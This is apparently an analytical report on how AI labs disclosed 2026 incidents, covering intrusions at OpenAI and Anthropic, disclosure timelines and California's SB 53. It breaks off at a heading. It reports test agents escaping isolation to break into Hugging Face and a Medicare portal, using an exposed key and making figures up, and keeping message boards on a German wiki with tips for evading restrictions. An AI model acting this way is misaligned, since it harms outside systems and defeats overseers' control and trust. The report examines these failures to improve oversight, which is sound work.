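None of these reports describes a researcher who hid a loss. The idea that one might is an inference from laboratories, armed forces and offices, where people keep quiet because they fear blame. Broad access probably makes silence more likely, because when hundreds of people can open a file, no one is clearly responsible for it and each person can assume that someone else would notice a problem. Dismissals may add to the fear. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device,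 DOJ says*. The researchers published a letter about the circumstances. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, colleagues with something to report may have become more cautious.

There is direct evidence that release dates affect security decisions. In emails seen by The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The reply was that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the newspaper's article, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards. Later, on 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs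 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is not known whether the schedule influenced that decision.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. It has since added another channel. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* explains that any employee can now flag a suspected misalignment incident for review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations can take longer, so how soon a case is published will depend on its classification as much as on the deadline.

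Executives at these labs have unusually strong reasons to put speed first. Some of the staff who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. These are critics' opinions, but several people reached them independently of the company's public statements.

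OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that observers expected Anthropic's listing to exceed SpaceX's valuation of $1.8 trillion. At that size, news that lowered a company's value by 1% would cost its owners $18 billion, 4,500 times the $4 million that Unisys paid the SEC for misleading investors about a hack. A listing also gives investors a legal claim to honest information, so the consequences of being caught hiding an incident are more serious. There is no public evidence that either lab hid an incident to protect its listing, and that motive is an inference from cases such as Yahoo's.

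The last link, from a lab to its government customers, is the least documented. An agency can receive bad news in confidence, so the lab can't easily claim that publicity would cause harm. But both the lab and an agency that relies on its models may prefer a quiet repair to a public inquiry. This too is an inference, drawn partly from the secrecy around the British Ministry of Defence's leak. A senior US official who voiced alarm about Anthropic's security in 2026 was reacting to a report by an outside security company that had broken into the lab's systems.

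### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the company's executives had to decide whether to disclose the breach. Jackson (2024) writes in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the hacker took details about the design of the company's AI technologies from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker is not thought to have got training data, algorithms or customer data. The Indian Express reports that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and that OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

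The executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and therefore not a threat to national security. The New York Times revealed the intrusion about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024, citing anonymous sources.

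This evidence does not prove that the decision was concealment. The board knew, and none of these accounts mentions a law requiring that anyone else be told. But the executives' reasons for the decision were weaker than they seem.

Whether customer data was stolen is a sensible test of whether to warn customers. In late 2025, OpenAI told users about a breach within two days of receiving the affected data, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI confirms major data breach exposing users' names, email addresses, and more*. But what a foreign government could gain from the design of GPT-4 doesn't depend on whether customer data was taken. The belief that the hacker acted alone also needed checking, and the FBI was better placed to check it than a company with an interest in keeping the matter quiet.

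Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, thought the danger from foreign governments was being neglected. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the intrusion. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024.

Aschenbrenner said he lost his job after raising these concerns with the board, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns* reports that he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denies that the dismissal was connected to his concerns. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company valued them but disagreed with what he had since claimed about its work (quoted in Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára*, 2024). *Security issues plague OpenAI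 as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. Colleagues could see only that a man had warned the board about security and later lost his job. Some may have decided to keep their own warnings to themselves, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

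### Who revealed the later cases

Outside security researchers got into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and each time they then told the lab. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to get into several OpenAI employees' accounts and, from there, the shared code repository. Plumb writes that they proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

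The researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI that year say it disregarded them at first, while OpenAI says it acted immediately. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, later apologised to Hacktron and that the company paid it $6,500. Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, said his report of a separate flaw in September reached the right team only after he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. If his experience is typical, outsiders without such contacts are an unreliable second channel for reporting security problems. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI raised its rewards for exceptional findings to as much as $172,000 in November.

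TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a start-up founded by former US government staff, broke into Anthropic and reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic could use Cathedral's report to find activity that its monitoring had missed, but it would get no such report from a thief.

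The two companies also disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Cathedral sells security services to the US government and benefits from alarm, while Anthropic had a share listing to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and considered them serious.

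Insiders are a separate danger. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. The alleged recording at OpenAI would also have been made by an insider. In a later filing, prosecutors said Alfozan had been in contact with a Saudi royal. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

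| Case | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging | By April 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times, from anonymous sources |
| Theft from Google | By March 2024, when police arrested the employee | Through the prosecution, which ended in a conviction in January 2026 | US authorities |
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI | July 2026 | September 2026 | Hacktron, in a blog post |
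| Recorder at OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department and OpenAI |
| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | By early October 2026 | Late October 2026 | The Washington Post, from Cathedral's report |

The public first learned of all three break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic from someone other than the lab. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reported Hacktron's case on 18 September, after a gap of about two months. That delay doesn't by itself suggest concealment, because researchers often wait to publish until a company has repaired the flaw.

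The 13 days of silence about the recorder were even better justified, because an announcement on 1 October would have warned Alfozan. According to the complaint, he went into the conference room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television where the device had been. Security staff allegedly found a second recorder in his bag the same day.

### Has anyone stolen a leading lab's weights?

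None of these company statements, court cases and press reports describes a confirmed theft of a leading lab's unreleased weights. This is less reassuring if such a theft would be unlikely to become public.

If the public rarely hears about thefts of model weights, the absence of reports is very weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at the news, that there is a 20% chance that a leading lab's weights have been stolen. If the public would hear about 90% of such thefts, finding no report should lower the estimate to about 2%. If the public would hear about half, the estimate should fall to 11%, and if it would hear about only 10%, to 18%.

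A theft normally becomes public only if the lab detects it and someone talks. People at labs do talk to reporters, so a theft that many employees knew about would have a fair chance of becoming public eventually. This can be slow: OpenAI's whole staff heard about the 2023 intrusion, but it took more than a year to reach the newspapers. Employees can't leak a theft that their lab hasn't detected. A thief who sold or published the weights might reveal it, but a government that wanted to keep using them would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

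If labs detect 30% of such thefts and 60% of those become public, the public learns of 18% of them. The absence of a public report then lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 20% to 17%. These numbers are invented, and outsiders can't estimate them much better because detection rates for stolen weights are not public. A lab's statement that it has "no indication" of a theft is stronger evidence if the lab can also show that its logs are complete and that it has searched them.

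### Searching 50 petabytes of records

In autumn 2026 OpenAI was carrying out a very large search of that kind, though for misconduct by its own AI agents rather than for thieves. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began going back through its stored records of agents' training and tests, which come to about 50 petabytes. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* gives the company's estimate that a person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text.

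OpenAI searches the records month by month, using about 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. A broad search picks out possible incidents, AI models review the results in three passes, and human investigators then examine each remaining case.

Repeated passes cut the human workload enormously but also lose some genuine cases. Suppose the broad search finds 10 million harmless episodes and 100 real incidents, and each pass keeps 5% of the harmless episodes and 95% of the real ones. After three passes

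10,000,000 × 0.05³ = 1,250 harmless episodes remain

100 × 0.95³ ≈ 86 real incidents remain

Investigators can check about 1,340 cases by hand, but they never see the other 14 incidents. The calculation also assumes that errors in the three passes are unrelated. If the same model does all three, it may miss the same kind of incident each time.

The search has found incidents that nobody had reported. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (also reported by Reuters in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI sends a notice when an agent has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It says this does not necessarily mean that the agent saw private information or compromised a system. After a month, OpenAI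 had found no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to find more cases, including some from months earlier.

If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, it could not have found most of the older cases, and some victims would probably never have known. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it should have informed the people affected much sooner. According to Information Age, he also agreed that a breach of an Australian Medicare data site "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs it.

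The agency therefore depended on OpenAI to keep the records, search them and send the email. OpenAI also decides which activity meets its criteria for a notice, and outsiders can't tell what the search has missed. An independent auditor could test the search without reading all 50 petabytes, by planting realistic but invented incidents in the records and counting how many reach the human investigators.

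## What AI labs disclosed in 2026, when and to whom

OpenAI searched its records and found break-ins that nobody outside the company had noticed. It varied widely in how soon it disclosed the incidents of 2026 and whom it told. It announced its agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face one day after discovering it. It told the Australian government about a break-in at a Medicare website at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it. It told the public that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after researchers and Reuters had published the story.

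The table lists these and other cases in which a lab's own agents reached systems outside the lab. All the dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the affected party heard from the lab | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
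| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May to 22 June | Possibly 21 June | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | After 18 September | OpenAI, in an email to the agency |
| Use of an exposed access key (OpenAI) | Unknown | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
| RubyGems, a store of software packages (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September | Outsiders |
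| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |

The third column is the hardest to fill in because an outsider usually can't tell when the people who could report an incident learned of it. Another team at the lab may have known for weeks by then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents running its models could carry out cyber-attacks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but while looking for ways to pass the test, some got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents'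 activity, and they connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said that it had "disclosed publicly the very next day". This is accurate if counted from 20 July, but the disclosure came ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission.

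The team's observation seems not to have reached the people who needed it. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal store of software packages, and it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed some of the security holes and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also deleted a message board that the agents had been keeping there. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know the board existed. The tests then resumed, and within days the agents had a new board.

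OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone hid the May sightings, and it is fairly common for a warning not to get from one team to another. On this evidence, OpenAI's internal reporting was poor for weeks, but the company disclosed promptly once it had made the connection. However, most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review. The researchers had only a few days in the company's offices, and their review covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The late-May sightings fell outside that week, so the review was poorly placed to find out whether anyone had held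 back a warning. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal blamed the arrangement more than the investigators, because groups like METR need OpenAI's goodwill to get access again.

Opinions of the announcement differed. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But Krueger said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

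OpenAI could have gained little from silence. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the FBI, so investigators were looking for whoever was responsible. In the holder's inequality, q was high. A better test of a lab's openness than this disclosure is what it does about an incident that outsiders haven't noticed or can't trace.

### The agents on the German wiki

DseWiki is a German website about programming that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the ten years before AI agents began to write on it on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) summarises what the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, later found by rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history.

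The agents were taking timed tests that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to share answers, links and advice on getting around their restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and the agents set up backup pages elsewhere on the site. The researchers counted about 17,000 posts on DseWiki and about 1,000 on other sites. Press accounts give somewhat different totals, and Nolan reports that the activity lasted about two months rather than one, but these differences don't affect the question of disclosure.

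The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, and roughly half of the names referred to OpenAI. This is weak evidence of a link to the company, because anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Stronger evidence dates from 21 June, when somebody using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first visited the site and browsed it as a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The agents may instead have stopped because the tests were due to end that week, or because the moderator's deletions had finally made the wiki useless, but neither possibility explains why someone at OpenAI was reading an obscure German wiki the day before.

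If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew 75 days before the story came out on 4 September. Leaders may have found out later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they had learned of the wiki some weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, which does not fully address the allegation about executives.

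OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had found out. It explained that it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already published, and not as a security incident. This explanation makes it harder to believe that the leaders were unaware, since a company can't classify an event it doesn't know about. Together with Reuters' sources, it makes it likely that people with the power to disclose the incident knew about it and decided not to.

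That still falls short of concealment, which requires someone who was entitled to be told. US law gave the public no right to hear about the wiki. The people who run it had a strong moral claim to be told, because a company's software had filled their site with thousands of posts and then evaded their attempts to remove them. It is unknown whether OpenAI ever contacted them.

The European Commission and Congress matter more as possible recipients. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when it arrived. That date determines whether OpenAI met the EU's reporting deadlines. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. The letter had no legal force, and refusing to answer is different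 from answering falsely. But if OpenAI's leaders already knew about the wiki when they read the question, they knowingly withheld that information.

On the public evidence, the wiki case looks most like concealment, but that isn't proven. The date of the report to Brussels could resolve much of the uncertainty.

### How the category decided who heard

OpenAI handled misbehaving agents in two ways. If an agent caused a security breach, the company followed an ordinary incident procedure, in which it contacted the victim, investigated and told the public. If an agent merely did something its developers had not intended, the company treated this as a research finding and reported it in publications such as system cards, the documents that labs issue about a new model's abilities and risks. System cards are written for researchers and come out when the model does. Because OpenAI treated the wiki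 case as research, nobody had the job of telling the site's owners.

The distinction has some merit. The agents did not have to break into the wiki, since anyone may edit it, and they are not known to have taken anyone's private data. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls the difference between the two cases real, and notes that European reporting categories don't fit the wiki incident neatly either. If a lab issued a security notice whenever an agent did something odd, the important notices would be easy to miss.

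But the wiki did not fit the research category well either. Some of its posts explained how to escape the isolated environments in which OpenAI tests its models. Anyone could read these posts, so the agents had in effect published weaknesses in the lab's security.

The claim that OpenAI had already shared similar cases is also weak. Its earlier publications described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, but describing a general problem does not disclose a specific incident. The SEC made a similar complaint about Unisys.

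The wiki case differs from Uber's relabelling of a theft as a bug bounty. OpenAI was already treating misalignment as research before the agents found the wiki, and nobody has shown that the label depended on a false statement. OpenAI may therefore have chosen the category out of honest habit. Such a habit can still be convenient, and people already dealing with one scandal have little reason to question a habit that spares them another.

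The label may also have harmed OpenAI. If staff discovered the wiki on 21 June and had told the security team, the people handling the outage two weeks later would have known that agents were building message boards where they could, and might have looked for one before restarting the tests. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to let security staff see misalignment cases even when no outsider needs to know about them.

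OpenAI now accepts part of the criticism. On 5 September, OpenAI said in a statement that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case is Australian, because the government had to publish records of it. On 23 November 2026 the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age built a timeline from them.

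An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
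| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
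| 17 September | Gallagher's advisers hear of it | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 92 |

The break-in happened late in the morning of 18 June in California, when it was already 19 June in some other time zones, so accounts that give either date agree. Some accounts give 18 July, which contradicts the documents and is probably a mistake for 18 June.

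The agency had not noticed the break-in during the first 54 days, and nobody else seems to have either. OpenAI found it only by going back through billions of its agents' runs, so it could not have concealed the break-in before then.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team knew by 12 August at the latest that an agent had got into a government system through a flaw that required no account or password. The flaw stayed open for another 34 days, and anyone else could have used it. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August.

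Workload may explain some of the wait, since the same search was turning up many other incidents and staff had to make sure they understood what the agent had done. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning and continued those checks afterwards, and it has conceded that it was too slow.

OpenAI also chose an unpromising channel, an email address where members of the public can report security flaws. The message sat there for almost 36 hours. The company had a team in Australia, which the signals agency contacted six days later, so someone there could have phoned. OpenAI was reasonably frank in the email. It said that one of its models had found the flaw and used it to read internal files, that there was no evidence of access to patients' records, and that it would brief the agency and supply evidence.

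This case shows a delay, but the Australian documents can't show why it happened, or what people at OpenAI were thinking between 12 August and 10 September. If someone there held the news back on purpose, that was concealment until OpenAI disclosed it. The strongest point against this reading is that OpenAI did eventually write to the agency, which might never have discovered the break-in by itself. A company that disclosed only when forced to would have kept quiet.

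### Nine days inside the Australian government

The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's staff needed the first five, including a weekend, to check that the flaw was real. This was sensible, since an inbox for public tips presumably receives many false reports. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Nothing they could have learned after that would have removed the need to tell ministers, but four more days passed before the news reached the office.

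The reports softened the news, much as Downs would have predicted. The agency escalated the incident on 15 September but marked its impact as "low". Three days later, a written briefing for the minister again called it "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Both descriptions could be defended on the facts about patients' records, but they were mild for what Information Age calls the first incident of its kind in Australia.

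By then, people in government were thinking about possible embarrassment. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff saw news reports that OpenAI had begun publishing such incidents, and asked whether it would publish this one. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. The next day a representative of the minister suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

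A victim can have honest reasons for wanting to delay an announcement. The agency was still searching its logs, and an announcement might have prompted other intruders to look for similar flaws. But the portal had been offline since 15 September, so the usual argument for waiting until a flaw is repaired was much weaker. Each level of government told the next within days, so this was not concealment inside the government. It does show that when a lab is slow to disclose, its victim may be quite willing to help it stay quiet.

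### What OpenAI promised in September

OpenAI published the rules that the minister's staff had been reading about on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Once any employee has flagged a possible misalignment incident, the company's safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

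| Track | Which cases belong in it | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Cases that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Cases that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify outsiders | None fixed |

These targets are far quicker than OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several of the six cases: some on 25 May (114 days before publication), one on 9 July (69 days) and one on 9 August (38 days). The gaps shrink because OpenAI published these cases on the same day, so they don't show that it was getting faster.

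In one case found on 25 May, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county came across an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates a very similar upload to October 2025. If the two uploads are the same case, it went unnoticed for about seven months and was not made public for nearly four more.

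OpenAI argues for the framework on the grounds that early reports let other developers look for the same problem as their models approach the same level of ability, and let outside researchers test whether the safeguards work. It therefore says it will publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. Previously, it collected examples and released them together. It also says that the industry has no common standard, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

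This is an improvement, particularly for small cases that would once have gone unreported until a system card came out. The reports also give discovery dates, so outsiders can check some of the delays.

More serious incidents may have no deadline. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the category for complex investigations involving third parties, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Medicare break-in would presumably have gone there too. The two best-known cases of agents harming outsiders would therefore have had no deadline, while a model's upload of a file about lakes would have had one of 12 days at most.

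Suppose OpenAI reviews 100 cases in a year, publishes 90 of them within 12 business days and takes six months over the other ten. It could truthfully say it had met every target it set. But if those ten include all the break-ins, the people who most needed to know would have gained nothing from the framework. A simple remedy would be a deadline for OpenAI to announce that a complex case exists and tell anyone affected, even if the details come later.

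Disclosure also depends on the senior safety and alignment staff who decide which track a case goes in. They probably care more about openness than most of their colleagues, but they work for the company that the report will embarrass. OpenAI says the first six cases are neither a complete account nor representative of how severe incidents can be, so outsiders can't judge from them what the reviewers decided to leave out.

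Critics have mostly objected that the framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki, and that a change to those laws would last longer than a company's promise. The Business Times reports that OpenAI has admitted to some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which hosts software packages for programmers.

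Another objection is that the framework depends on staff being willing to flag cases, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October may have made some of them less willing. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of what is wrong with self-policing, though Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies and so is not neutral.

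In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company, opening a route for disclosure that depends less on its own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

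Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee mentioned an unreported incident over lunch, Apollo could therefore look into it but couldn't publish it on that basis alone, and readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

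### The other labs

OpenAI's record looks worse than its competitors' partly because more of it is visible. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened, but it gives no dates and does not say whether Meta's or Moonshot's agents reached anyone else's systems. Google is not on its list, but a lab with few disclosures has not necessarily had few incidents. A lab that has never reviewed its agents' records will have little to disclose, so a low count can be a bad sign, as in Edmondson's hospital study.

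Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that Anthropic had disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests behind them dated back to April. Up to four months passed between the earliest test and the announcement. Anthropic revealed the breaches itself, which counts in its favour. It did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which had given any lab that ran similar tests an obvious reason to check its own.

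How well Anthropic behaved depends on when its staff first understood what had happened and when they told the three organisations. It would have behaved well if it found the three break-ins while looking through its records in late July and published them within days. It would have behaved much worse if it had known since April and waited until a competitor had taken the worst of the publicity, but the announcement and its date would have been the same.

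## What the law obliges AI labs to report

OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into one of its websites. Whether such a delay is illegal depends mainly on what the law counts as an incident. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents to a government body. The three state laws have short deadlines, but they leave out most of what labs disclosed in 2026, and a lab can lose a copy of its best model without having to report anything under any of the three.

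### Stolen weights in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These "frontier developers" must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

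- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
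- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is known to have been harmed, the theft is not an incident the lab must report. By contrast, US laboratories must report the theft of a dangerous pathogen immediately, whether or not anyone falls ill.

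The injury condition also delays the deadline. Suppose a lab discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its weights. In October the thief uses the model in an attack that injures several people, and on 1 December the lab learns that the attack involved its model. Its report is due by 16 December, 290 days after it discovered the theft. If nobody ever connects the attack to the stolen model, the lab never has to report the theft. This could easily happen if the thief runs the model on their own computers.

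SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a lab to warn anyone that a thief is about to use its model to hurt people for the first time. Legislators probably didn't intend this, and a court might try to avoid that reading.

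Other parts of SB 53 partly fill the gap. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A lab that discovered a theft could break this rule by assuring the public that its weights were safe, but not by saying nothing.

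Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only California's attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them. Even for a large lab, a $1 million penalty is a weak incentive to report an incident that might cost its shareholders billions. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might override the duty to report to California.

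From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary could accurately list no incidents even if thieves had copied the weights of two labs that year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend changes every year to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

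### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

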